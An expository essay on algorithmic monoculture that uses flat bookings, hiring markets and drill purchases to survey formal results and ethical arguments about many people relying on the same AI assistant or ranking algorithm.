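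The loss is only 0.006 per traveller, or a quarter of one percent. If each step up in quality were worth $100, that would be about 57 cents. Picking at random would be worth 2, so sharing the assistant loses 2.3% of what the travellers' own judgment adds over picking at random. The model leaves out the time it takes to compare flats, and saving a few minutes would probably be worth more than 57 cents.

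The paradox also requires the assistant to be only slightly better than the travellers. If their own $q$ is 0.50, the assistant's must be between about 0.450 and 0.468, and the loss within this range is never more than about 0.45%. An assistant more accurate than this makes both travellers better off even when they share it. If the assistant is less accurate, a traveller does better to keep their own judgment once the other has the assistant.

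### The theorem

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the paradox doesn't depend on these particular numbers. They assume that a ranking approaches the true order as its accuracy grows, that its probabilities change smoothly with accuracy, and that a more accurate ranking gives a better top choice even after some candidates are removed. Their theorem also needs two other conditions.

One is a *preference for the first position*. Let $\pi$ and $\sigma$ be independent, equally accurate rankings, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the true values of the candidates that $\pi$ puts first and second. The condition is

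$$E[\pi_1 - \pi_2 \mid \pi_1 \neq \sigma_1] > 0$$

In words, when the two rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either ranking is still worth more on average than the runner-up on that same ranking. Equivalently, a firm hiring second would rather use a fresh ranking than its competitor's, if both are equally accurate.

The other condition, a *preference for weaker competition*, requires that a firm hiring second do better on average when its competitor used a less accurate ranking. Such a competitor more often leaves a good candidate available.

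If both conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. But the two firms would hire better people in total if both used their recruiters than if both used the algorithm.

The proof gradually raises the algorithm's accuracy from the recruiters' level. At first, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm prefers its own recruiter, because an independent ranking is better than an equally accurate copy of the competitor's. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm must be indifferent ($q = 0.468$ in the flat example). At that point, sharing the algorithm is as good for the firm as using a recruiter against a competitor with the algorithm. Using a recruiter against another recruiter is better than either, because the competition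 is weaker, so both firms would do better with recruiters than with a shared algorithm. This remains true if the algorithm is slightly more accurate, even though each firm then strictly prefers to use it.

The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, whatever the candidates' true values. They also hold for three candidates ranked by true value plus a random error, if the errors follow a normal or Laplace distribution. But with 15 candidates and Laplace errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case where a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor. The Plackett-Luce model fills each place on the ranking by a random draw from the remaining candidates. Sharing a ranking has no effect in this model, because the runner-up on a shared ranking is as good, on average, as the highest-ranked remaining candidate on a new one.

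Their numerical examples also give small losses. In one example, three candidates have values spread evenly around zero, and sharing the algorithm lowers the total by about 4%. A random hire there is worth zero, so the 4% is comparable with the 2.3% for the flats. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The loss can be much larger if a bad hire costs a firm more than the person produces. In some such cases, the firms as a group lose money with the algorithm, although the best possible outcome would be a gain.

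### A limit on the loss

Numerical examples can't show how large the loss might be in other cases. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) proved an upper limit. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They allow any number of firms, and each firm may choose among several shared and private advisers. They measure the loss by the *price of anarchy*:

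$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\text{total value under the best choice of advisers}}{\text{total value in the worst equilibrium}}$$

In an equilibrium, no chooser would gain by changing adviser alone. For the two travellers, the best total is 4.506 and the only equilibrium gives 4.472, so the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the two, is 1.008. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, this ratio is at most 2 for any number of firms, so firms in equilibrium hire candidates worth at least half of what they could have got by coordinating their choice of advisers.

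Their proof compares an equilibrium with the best arrangement. In the equilibrium, earlier firms will have hired some of the people a firm would hire in the best arrangement. If these people account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium includes that half. Otherwise, people worth at least half of the best total are still available when their firm's turn comes. Firms could get at least this much by switching to the advisers they use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, the firms must already be getting at least half of the best total.

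The limit requires that no candidate has a negative value, so it doesn't cover hires that lose money. It also requires *stochastic consistency*, which means that for any two candidates, if everyone else's place in the ranking is fixed, the better one must be at least as likely to rank above the other as below it. Ordinary random error satisfies this, but a systematic bias may not. For example, an assistant that usually ranks a famous flat above a better but unknown one would violate it.

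Without this condition, the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and colleagues also give a limit for milder violations. If the right order is always at least $1 - \delta$ times as likely as the wrong one, the price of anarchy is at most

$$1 + \frac{1}{(1-\delta)^2}$$

The limit is about 2.2 for $\delta = 0.1$ and 5 for $\delta = 0.5$. In Chu and Hou's skincare test, Claude chose an unknown brand with a slightly better rating only 22% of the time. If the better-rated cream really was better, a ranking this biased would raise the limit to about 14, too high to be very reassuring.

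Even the limit of 2 is a worst case, and the example that approaches it is artificial. With ten firms, it has 1,024 candidates, only two of them valuable. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and the rest in random order. Another always puts both valuable candidates in its top ten. Every firm uses the ranking that puts the best candidate first, in the hope of choosing before the others, so the other valuable candidate is almost always missed. The firms would do better if they all used the second ranking, but they would still be sharing one. The example therefore shows that firms can settle on the wrong shared adviser. It does not show that sharing an adviser can halve the value that independent judgments would deliver.

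### Many firms and many applicants

Independent judgments have a larger advantage when there are many firms. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) studied a market with more applicants than jobs. All firms want the applicants with the highest true value $v$ but see only an estimate, $v + X$, where $X$ is random error. Under monoculture, the firms share one estimate of each applicant. Under *polyculture*, they use different algorithms, and Peng and Garg assume that their errors are fully independent.

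Applicants also have preferences, which in the main model are random. The market settles on a *stable matching*, in which no firm and applicant would both rather have each other than what they got. In practice, each firm sets a bar and makes an offer to everyone whose estimate exceeds it, and applicants accept the offer they like most. Because the firms are otherwise alike, they all set the same bar. With $m$ firms, an applicant therefore gets a job if

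$$v + X > P_{\text{mono}} \quad \text{or} \quad v + \max(X_1, \ldots, X_m) > P_{\text{poly}}$$

under monoculture and polyculture respectively, where $P$ is the bar. Under polyculture, one firm with a high enough estimate is sufficient.

When many firms judge applicants independently, at least one firm overrates nearly every applicant, so being overrated gives little advantage. Suppose Alice is better than Bob, and errors are spread evenly over a fixed range, with Bob's estimate beating Alice's 25% of the time at any one firm. If ten firms estimate each of them, Bob's highest estimate beats Alice's highest only about 1.3% of the time. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, polyculture tends toward hiring only the best applicants, while under monoculture, adding firms leaves hiring errors unchanged. Independent judgments can therefore select better applicants than a shared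 judgment, even if each is much less accurate.

This result depends on very large errors being rare enough, as they are with a normal distribution. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that independent judgments have the opposite effect when extreme errors are more common. The highest estimate any firm makes of an applicant then depends mostly on whether some firm greatly overrated them, and in a large market the firms end up hiring at random. A shared estimate might be much better in that case. Nobody seems to know how common extreme errors are when different people or assistants judge flats.

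Monoculture has an advantage for applicants, because anyone who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their favourite one. Since the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture leaves no more people without a job than polyculture does, but more of those people are good applicants. Some applicants have a better chance of getting their favourite job under monoculture but a worse chance of getting any job.

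Applying widely doesn't help under monoculture, since every firm uses the same estimate. Under polyculture, each application is another chance, so people who can submit more applications have an advantage, and firms become less able to tell good applicants from persistent ones. In simulations with 1,000 applicants and ten firms, Peng and Garg found the same patterns when applicants tended to want the same jobs.

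Travellers choosing flats are like the firms, and flat owners are like the applicants. The best flats fill up first if travellers judge independently and extreme errors are rare, but if travellers share an assistant, some good flats stay empty while worse ones get guests. The advantage for applicants mostly disappears here, since owners seldom care which of two paying guests turns up.

These results seem more worrying than a price of anarchy of at most 2. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) reconciles the two by noting that Peng and Garg impose monoculture on firms, and argues that it can do only modest harm if firms are free to reject it. This may be right, but Kleinberg and colleagues proved their limit only for the simpler market in which firms take turns, and they describe the loss in Peng and Garg's model as an open question.

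### When judgments agree more about some than others

Advisers can also agree closely about one group of candidates and disagree about another. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022, revised December 2025) studied the effects of this difference, which they call *differential correlation*, in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, using college admissions as their example. Each college may treat both groups fairly on its own, with the same spread of scores in each, but a candidate's scores vary more from college to college in one group than in the other.

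In an invented example of this effect, two equally large groups apply to two colleges that have places for 40.5% of the applicants. At first, both colleges judge everyone independently. Each applicant has a 23% chance of passing at a given college, and 40.5% pass at one or both. The colleges then start using the same test for group A, so its members pass at both colleges or at neither. Keeping the same standards would leave some places empty, so the colleges lower them until everyone has a 30% chance of passing at each college.

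Students in both groups are now more likely to get into their favourite college (30% instead of 23%). But only 30% of group A get a place anywhere, compared with 51% of group B, because someone in group B who is rejected by one college has a separate chance at the other. Castera and colleagues prove that, in general, more correlation for any group gives more students their first choice but leaves more of that group without a place.

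They assume that places are scarce, that students prefer any college to none, and that more correlation lowers every college's bar. The last assumption always holds with two colleges. With more, they prove it only if the colleges are equally large and students' preferences are evenly spread. In simulations with three colleges, it failed in 38 of 324 combinations of settings, though where bars rose, they rose only slightly.

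Something similar could happen to the options that assistants propose. A traveller who asks three assistants to suggest guesthouses from memory won't hear about one that opened after every current model's training data ends. An older guesthouse might appear in one answer even if the other two leave it out. In Chen, Weng and Moro's test of restaurant recommendations, the five models tended to leave out the same venues, which is consistent with this.

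### Choosing at the same moment

Unlike the travellers in the flat example, people who apply for something at the same time don't know which option has gone, so they may waste their effort on one that someone else gets. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) analysed this problem in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*. In their model, all firms see the same score for each applicant, the probability $s$ of passing an interview, and each firm can interview only a limited number of people. If an applicant who passes at one firm passes at all of them, and $n$ firms interview that person, each hires them with probability $s/n$.

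A firm should therefore sometimes skip a strong applicant. If it and one other firm both interview someone with an 80% chance of passing, it makes the hire 40% of the time. It would do better to interview someone with a 50% chance whom no other firm interviews. If ten firms with one interview each all follow the ranking, they interview the same person and make at most one hire between them.

The potential loss is much larger here than in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. When firms can interview only a few people, choosing strategically can raise the number of hires almost in proportion to the number of firms, and comes close to the best a central planner could achieve. But to choose strategically, a firm needs to know how many others want the same applicant. Baek and colleagues found that it would need hundreds of observations to work this out from its own results, even in a very simple case.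 The firm would therefore have to get this information from whoever runs the shared system.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, ran a similar experiment with real language models in a simulated market for road freight. Every day for 30 days, each of 50 agents chose among 20 carriers to transport a load. The carriers had limited capacity and raised their prices when demand was high. Each agent ranked three carriers, and its load went to the first with enough room.

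In one simulated market, GPT agents sent 34 to 38 of the first day's 50 requests to the same carrier, which was also the most common first choice of the Claude and Gemini agents. It was the cheapest of the very reliable carriers, so the choice was sensible, but it couldn't transport all those loads. Its price reached the maximum by day 13, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Across the runs with GPT, the share of first choices going to the three most requested carriers fell from 79% to 42%. Capacity limits and prices therefore spread the demand, but the average price in those runs rose from 0.53 to 0.96, which halved what the buying agents gained from the trade.

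Carriers transported about 90% of the agents' loads when the agents had slightly different priorities, such as low cost or reliability. That share fell to 23% when Ezaki and colleagues gave every agent the same fixed scoring rule. Assistants with similar preferences may therefore do far better as a group than assistants with identical ones.

Showing each carrier's remaining capacity, as Baek and colleagues recommend doing with this kind of information, reduced the top three's final share from 46% to 29% and doubled the agents' gains. Mixing GPT, Claude and Gemini agents lowered the share only to 41%, and with just five runs that drop could be chance. Mixing them is unlikely to help much if all three already have the same favourite.

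Shorter lists of carriers also made the GPT agents' choices less concentrated. When each agent saw ten or fewer carriers, drawn at random for each load, the top three ended with only 26 to 31% of first choices. The agents also gained more from the trade, despite having fewer options. With Claude agents, the top three's share stayed low at every list length.

### What carries over to purchases

All of these losses arise because one chooser's gain leaves less for the others. A *rival option* is one that becomes unavailable to others once someone takes it, such as a particular flat for a given week. A mass-produced drill or a software library is non-rival in this sense, because two people can choose the same one.

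Suppose the three flats were drills instead, so that both buyers could take the top drill on their ranking. Each would expect a drill worth 2.429 using their own judgment and 2.472 using the shared assistant, so the more accurate adviser is better for both. The loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model disappears because a buyer's expected value no longer depends on whether anyone else uses the assistant.

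Sharing the assistant still makes the buyers' mistakes coincide. Both would miss the best drill 40% of the time, compared with 18% if they judged independently. But each buyer would miss it less often (40% of the time instead of 43%), so on average they gain. This gain doesn't address the moral objection that the same sellers may lose everywhere, or the worry that nobody will try anything new.

Many purchases fall between these extremes. A hotel with 200 rooms can take both travellers, but not 2,000 who follow the same advice for the same weekend. So a recommendation can be harmless when few people use an assistant but cause trouble when many do. A popular drill may sell out for a month, but its maker can produce more. Diners compete for restaurant tables on a Saturday evening, but hardly at all on a quiet Tuesday.

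Differences in taste also matter, but the hiring models leave them out by assuming that everyone agrees on what is best. One traveller may want a quiet street and another a short walk to the station. An assistant that accounts for this will send them to different flats. If it instead gives everyone the same list, they compete more and get flats that suit them less well. Peng and Garg expect monoculture to do more harm when firms have different needs, but they didn't prove it.

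The formal models probably exaggerate how independent people's own judgments are. Travellers who ignore the assistant may still read the same reviews or start at the top of the same booking site. Using assistants from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

However, two people who ask the same assistant rarely get the same ranking, as SparkToro's test showed. If an assistant's errors were purely random from one answer to the next, two travellers who used it would get independent rankings, each more accurate than their own judgment, and both would be better off. The paradox comes from errors that recur in every answer, such as a preference for well-known flats.

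## Exclusion, learning and exploration: the arguments over monoculture

If an assistant underrates the same good flat in every answer, each traveller loses a little, but the owner may lose most of the guests who rely on the assistant. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model measures only how well the choosers do, so it leaves out the owner's loss. Most critics of monoculture start instead with the people whom a shared algorithm turns down.

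### Rejected by every firm

Kyle Behm applied for many jobs and got only rejections. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to mark him down for a mental health condition. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan recount his case, which comes from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). If each firm had judged Behm in its own way, a bad judgment by one would have lost him only that firm's job.

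The philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors call this *systemic exclusion*. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), she and Deborah Hellman argued that it is unfair to the people it affects, even if the algorithm is accurate overall and those people have no race, sex or similar trait in common. In the abstract of a talk for MIT's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), Creel says that mistakes are inevitable, but that different people tend to make different ones, whereas an applicant assessed again by the same model may be subject to the same mistake.

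Creel also makes a version of the argument based on *contractualism*, the moral theory that a rule is wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably reject it. According to Hedden and Raghavan, she argues that people excluded by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject the system if a workable, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion and not just move it to other people. She prefers that each firm add some randomness to its decisions.

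Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They compare the share of people who fail everywhere with the share that chance alone would produce:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every firm rejects}}{\text{product of the firms' rejection rates}}$$

If two firms each reject half of the same applicants independently, 25% of the applicants are rejected by both and $H$ is 1. If the firms use the same algorithm, 50% are rejected by both and $H$ is 2.

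To test whether shared data raises $H$, the team trained simple models to make several predictions about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance, and counted wrong predictions, rather than rejections, as failures. The models learned either from one shared sample or from separate samples of the same size. Error rates were almost identical in the two cases, but models that shared a sample generally made more of their errors about the same people. In the American census data, $H$ stayed close to 1 for racial groups even where it was higher for individuals, so an audit that only compares groups could miss the problem.

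Sharing a large general-purpose model had mixed effects. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, image classifiers built on one such model, CLIP, concentrated their errors less than classifiers trained from scratch.

Bommasani and colleagues explain why such concentration is harmful by drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that people in a just society relate to one another as equals. One rejection doesn't threaten this, but someone shut out of all employment, education or credit can't take part as an equal. Bommasani and colleagues also admit that when there are more candidates than jobs, some people will be left without one whatever method the firms use.

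### Does a shared algorithm leave more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan build their reply on that last point. Suppose firms hire in turn from one shared ranking. The runner-up at the first firm gets the job at the next, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. As in Peng and Garg's model, the number of jobs is fixed, so with 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without work under both monoculture and polyculture. Polyculture would get more people hired if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but only because there would then be more jobs.

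Polyculture doesn't clearly protect minorities either. If the only algorithm in use ranks a whole group at the bottom, nobody in that group gets a job. Ninety different algorithms are unlikely to share such an extreme bias, but under polyculture people can still end up without a job even if no algorithm ranks them last. If all 90 firms rank a candidate second and each has a different favourite, every firm hires its favourite and she isn't hired.

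Polyculture also does not guarantee that people take turns being left out. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire A and C again, and B is still out of work. Under monoculture, whenever a different candidate ranks last, a different candidate goes without a job.

Creel would add that fewer applications reach a human reader under monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan answer that getting past the first screening does little for an applicant who isn't hired, apart from providing some encouragement or interview practice.

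This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture excludes more people. It also weakens the contractualist argument, because an alternative that only moves exclusion elsewhere fails Creel's own test. But the reply assumes that firms fill all their jobs. In Baek and colleagues' model, firms that share a ranking and interview at the same time may pursue the same few people and leave jobs empty. The reply would also be little comfort to Behm, because even if ten people go without work under either system, under monoculture a single mistake about him is enough to make him one of them.

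### Sellers who come second

The reply works for jobs because once a firm hires the best candidate, she is no longer available to other firms. Hedden and Raghavan accept that it fails where several selectors can choose the same person, as with film awards. Every jury can give its best-actor award to the same actor, so juries that shared a ranking would probably leave more actors without a prize.

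They don't apply this point to sellers, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from their argument. A mass-produced drill is non-rival, in that every buyer can choose the same model. Suppose there are five equally good drill makers and 1,000 buyers, who each buy the drill their assistant ranks first. If all the assistants share one ranking, one maker sells 1,000 drills and the other four sell none. The second-ranked maker does no better than the fifth, whereas a second-ranked job-seeker gets work as soon as there are two vacancies.

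Now suppose the buyers are spread over five assistants, each with an independent and random favourite. The chance that no assistant favours a given maker is $0.8^5$, or 33%, so on average only 1.6 of the five makers sell nothing. The number of excluded sellers therefore depends on whether the advisers are independent, unlike the number of people without jobs.

Competition is also less likely to correct the problem. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people would stop watching awards shows that repeated earlier results. Drug companies would not all pursue the compound an algorithm ranks first, because only one of them can patent it. Someone buying a drill usually has no such reason to avoid the one a neighbour bought.

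The exclusion objection is therefore stronger for sellers than for job-seekers if we count how many lose out, but each seller's loss is usually less serious. A drill maker can still sell through shops and advertisements, and a company's interest in finding customers matters less than a person's need for work, though the owner of a one-person workshop is closer to Behm's position. Sales would also rarely be as lopsided as in the example, because real assistants name several options and buyers have different needs. And if one drill is the best, most buyers should choose it.

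### Trying again and gaming the test

Monoculture might also limit how much people can improve their own prospects. An applicant rejected by one firm can rewrite her CV, practise for interviews and do better at the next. If the firms pass her score along, this effort is useless. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible shared algorithm would account for new qualifications and recent work. They also note that the people who gain from sending more applications under polyculture tend to be wealthier.

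The opposite worry is that applicants can more easily game a single algorithm, raising their scores without getting better at the job. Hedden and Raghavan describe an earlier model of this by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which gaming adds a lot to one score and nothing to the others, while real improvement adds a little to every score. Suppose a trick adds 10 points to one algorithm's score and real improvement adds 4 points to each. With only one algorithm, the trick raises the score more. If firms average the scores from five algorithms, the trick adds 2 points and improvement still adds 4.

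But separate algorithms don't average their scores. An applicant who needs only one job can pick one firm and learn to game its algorithm. Combining the five algorithms into one shared score would discourage gaming more than leaving them separate, so a monoculture can be harder to game.

Sometimes a change just moves the advantage from some people to others. Suppose half of American colleges accept only the SAT entrance exam and half accept only the ACT. If all colleges start to accept both, students can take whichever exam suits them and apply anywhere. But students who had time to prepare for both exams lose their advantage over everyone else.

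Sellers have similar incentives. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, rewording one phone cover's listing greatly increased its sales when Gemini was the shopper. If everyone shopped with Gemini, that rewording would work on the whole market, while making a better phone cover should help with any assistant.

### What independent judgments add

Hedden and Raghavan take the objections about information more seriously. When several algorithms judge the same candidate, averaging their scores partly cancels out their independent errors. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging 25 scores reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.1.

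In a simulation of hiring from 1,000 candidates, the candidates' true values had a standard deviation of 1 and the scores had errors of 0.5. Firms with independent scores hired better people than firms that shared one score, but firms did slightly better still when they all used the average of the independent scores, called an *ensemble*. An ensemble is a form of monoculture, since every firm uses the same ranking, but each decision uses all the scores, whereas under polyculture each firm uses only its own.

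So sharing a ranking doesn't have to make hiring less accurate, as long as the ranking uses as much information as the separate ones did. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared ranking can do this in practice. One firm may give applicants a personality test while another looks at their social media, and collecting both for everyone may not be worthwhile. To reproduce the judgments of many human managers, a designer would have to ask each manager about each candidate, which would defeat the purpose of automating the decision.

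They add that errors under polyculture aren't fully independent either, since hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive people and underrate people with foreign accents.

An ensemble of assistants would be much easier to build, since a program can put the same question to five language models and combine the answers. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the models share, so if all five overrate well-known drills, their average rating will also be too high.

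### The drill that nobody tries

Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that a shared algorithm may keep proposing options that have already done well (*exploitation*) and rarely try uncertain ones that could be better (*exploration*).

Suppose thousands of reviews show that one drill satisfies 70% of its buyers, and a new drill would satisfy 80%. An assistant recommends the new drill to five people, and only three of them like it. Its score is now 60%, so the assistant goes back to the old drill. Nobody buys the new one any more, so no further evidence comes in and its score stays at 60%. A drill that satisfies 80% of buyers has a 26% chance of satisfying three or fewer of the first five.

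The assistant made no obvious mistake. As Hedden and Raghavan note, nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse just to inform later customers. But if four assistants each ran their own trial with five buyers, the chance that all four would drop the better drill would be only about 0.5%.

Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this with a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard model in which people repeatedly choose among options and see results only for the option they choose. There are two options, and everyone picks the one with the better average so far. Eventually the choices settle on one option for good. Let $p$ be the chance that they settle on the worse one. Under polyculture, $k$ separate groups each learn only from their own results. Someone who could see all the results would fail to identify the better option only if every group had settled on the worse one, because otherwise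 there would be plenty of evidence about the better option. In the long run, therefore,

$$P(\text{failure under polyculture}) \le p^k < p = P(\text{failure under monoculture})$$

for any given starting evidence that leaves both outcomes possible.

The theorem is about what society could learn, not how well buyers do. Each separate group is as likely to settle on the worse option as a single large group. In the drill example, on average about one of the four assistants would still drop the better drill. Its users benefit from the other three only if evidence from those assistants reaches them, for instance through public reviews. But if the assistants shared every result immediately, they would act like a single group and lose the advantage of being separate.

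Hiring forces some exploration because firms can't all hire the top candidate, so some must try others. Even so, in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, polyculture chose better people than an ordinary monoculture and produced more information about who was good. An ensemble that pooled all the firms' starting information chose better people than either and produced about as much information as polyculture.

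That result probably doesn't carry over to drills, which everyone can buy at once. An ensemble that pools the evidence and recommends the current favourite to every buyer is equivalent to the single group in the theorem. To explore as well as polyculture does, it would have to keep its members' rankings separate and use different ones for different buyers.

Hedden and Raghavan give several reasons why exploration may not fail in practice. Companies such as Google and Netflix deliberately show some results they expect to be worse, to learn about them. Differences in taste and people who ignore the recommendations also help. A few people who enjoy taking risks may provide enough evidence for everyone.

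Assistants also vary their answers, but this helps only products that have some chance of appearing. Even Craftsman never appeared when Malthouse and colleagues simply asked for drills, and a new maker would be unlikely to do better. If an assistant did consider that maker's drill, Chu and Hou's skincare test suggests it would still choose a known brand when the two looked equally good.

An algorithm designed to explore would give the new drill an advantage instead. The *upper confidence bound* method ranks each option by the highest quality that is plausible given the evidence. If three out of five buyers are satisfied, the true rate could be as high as about 95%, whereas with 700 out of 1,000 it could not plausibly be much above 73%. The method would therefore recommend the new drill until more evidence came in. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of a large American company's hiring data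 in which this method selected a more diverse group of candidates than choosing those with the best estimates did. But they doubt that a shared algorithm would use it, since it would disadvantage today's users to benefit later ones.

### Choosing by lottery

Deliberate randomness can also keep a shared algorithm from always picking the same winners. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend it mainly as fair. They follow the philosopher John Broome, who argues that people can have a claim to something even when others have a stronger one. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%. Automatically choosing the first patient ignores the second's almost equal claim. Broome would hold a lottery in which stronger claims get better odds.

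Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objected that this seems much less fair when the chances are 99% and 1%. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest holding the lottery only among people near the cut-off. With 50 places for 200 applicants, for example, the top 25 would get a place outright, and the next 50 would enter a weighted lottery for the other 25.

In one of their simulations, a lottery of this kind lowered the expected benefit by about 2%. When more than two decision-makers used it, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by over 20%. That share could fall because several decision-makers in the simulation can select the same person, as firms do when they offer interviews. If each person could take only one place, a lottery would change who goes without but not how many people do, so the result is compatible with the argument that the number of people without jobs is fixed.

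Drawing lots also did little harm with real data on unemployed people in Switzerland. Jain and colleagues gave places on an imaginary support programme to the quarter of people whom a model rated most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. Only about 63% of those selected did, so the ranking was already far from exact. Drawing lots for half of the places made the programme just 0.8% less successful at reaching people who stayed unemployed that long.

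In another version, Jain and colleagues used disagreement between models to decide who should enter the lottery. They trained 11 models on different samples of the data. People selected by all 11 got a place, and people selected by only some entered a lottery, with odds based on how many models had selected them. With one type of model, this randomised 32% of the places and lowered the share that went to the long-term unemployed from 64.3% to 64.1%. The method preserves some of the variety of polyculture, unlike an ensemble that averages the models' scores.

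Hedden and Raghavan aren't convinced that fairness requires any of this. They point out that Broome finds his view of unequal claims plausible but doesn't argue for it, and that fairness might instead require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. Jain and colleagues limit their proposal to scarce goods to which people have competing claims. They would not randomise criminal verdicts, because a court has to judge each defendant separately.

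A brand's odds of appearing in an assistant's answers depend on its place in the training text and on the model's tuning, not on the strength of its claim, so the ordinary variation in those answers isn't a lottery of this kind. For drills, exploration is probably a better reason to randomise than fairness to the makers. Choosing at random among equally good drills leaves the buyer no worse off. If an assistant gave one buyer in twenty a less certain option with an expected satisfaction rate 2 percentage points lower, the average across all buyers would drop by only 0.1 points, but the whole loss would fall on that one buyer.

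## What a narrow set costs the person who delegates, and what widens it

People ask an assistant to suggest a drill partly to avoid the work of choosing one, and a list of five names does reduce that work. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes field experiments in which an online shopping platform used AI to refine shoppers' search queries. The shoppers viewed fewer products before clicking or buying, which the paper attributes to better matches. A popular drill is also often a safe choice for a buyer who knows little about drills.

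But the popular drill may suit this buyer badly, and a better or cheaper one may be missing from the list. The buyer can't easily tell, because the list doesn't show how many drills it leaves out.

### One brand for everyone

Suppose that for 60% of people brand A is worth 10 and brand B is worth 6, and for everyone else it is the reverse. An assistant that knows nothing about the person should propose A, which yields an average of

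$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 6 = 8.4$$

Giving everyone the brand that suits them would yield 10. If one question can reveal the buyer's type, it is worth asking as long as the burden on the user is less than 1.6.

The benefit is very uneven, though. If we subtract 1 for having to answer, users who prefer B end up with 9 instead of 6, while those who prefer A end up with 9 instead of 10. Asking raises the average from 8.4 to 9, but most users would be slightly worse off and might complain about the question.

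The question is worth less when nearly everyone wants the same thing. If a share $p$ of people prefer A, a perfect answer is worth $4(1-p)$, which is 1.6 at 60% but only 0.2 at 95%. An unreliable answer is worth less. If the answer identifies the right brand 90% of the time, the average value is 9.6 before subtracting the burden of asking, so when $p$ is 60%, the question is worthwhile only if that burden is less than 1.2.

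More variety doesn't help by itself. An assistant that proposed A to a random 60% of people and B to the others would look less biased but would yield only 8.08 on average, less than if it always proposed A. Verbalized sampling has the same limit if the user sees only one of the options, since it varies the answers without giving the assistant any information about the buyer. Showing everyone both brands, with a sentence on whom each one suits, could yield nearly 10, because buyers have information about themselves that the assistant lacks.

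When the list is longer, the people who lose out are those whom none of its options suit. Suppose one buyer in twenty values A and B at 6 each and would value a third brand, C, at 10. Leaving C out lowers satisfaction by 4 for each of these buyers but by only 0.2 on average across all buyers, so the loss would be hard to see in an average satisfaction score.

### Do people choose worse with an assistant?

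A good test would give people the same catalogue with and without an assistant and measure how much they value what they choose. Allu and Kagan (2026) came close to this in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* They asked residents of New York and New Jersey to pick an event from several thousand Ticketmaster listings in New York City. One group used ordinary filters for date and event type, another used a chat assistant, and a third used both filters and an AI-powered search box. The AI could propose only events from the same catalogue. Participants had a chance of winning tickets to the event they picked, which gave them a reason to choose well.

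Allu and Kagan then asked how much the tickets were worth to each person, using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, under which people do best by answering honestly. In its usual form, a random draw sets a price, and people buy at that price if they said the item was worth at least that much to them. Anyone who overstates the value risks paying more than the item is worth to them, and anyone who understates it risks missing a price they would have been happy to pay.

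People with filters and AI valued their event about 22% more than people who had only chat. Chat users also spent 26% more time per session and rated both the search and the event they found lower. Filters alone did about as well as filters with AI, and in the chat version newer models did no better than an old one. So an assistant doesn't always save time, at least when it replaces a menu.

The loss came mainly from people who were browsing. Those looking for a particular artist, team or venue did just as well with chat. Without a menu, people who were browsing had to guess what the catalogue contained, and they often searched too narrowly or asked for kinds of event it didn't have. Writing requests also seems to have taken effort away from examining the results, since chat users tended to pick something near the top of the list. Both habits were associated with lower valuations.

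This is good evidence that seeing too few options can hurt people. But the users' own requests narrowed the search, and the study didn't test whether the AI preferred famous events. Such a preference could have made things worse, or helped by bringing up good events people hadn't thought of.

One experiment found no clear loss to people who chose a book through a chat assistant. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chat assistant. Chat users were more satisfied with the experience than search users, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. When the researchers offered participants a dollar instead of the book, 30 to 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear difference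 between groups.

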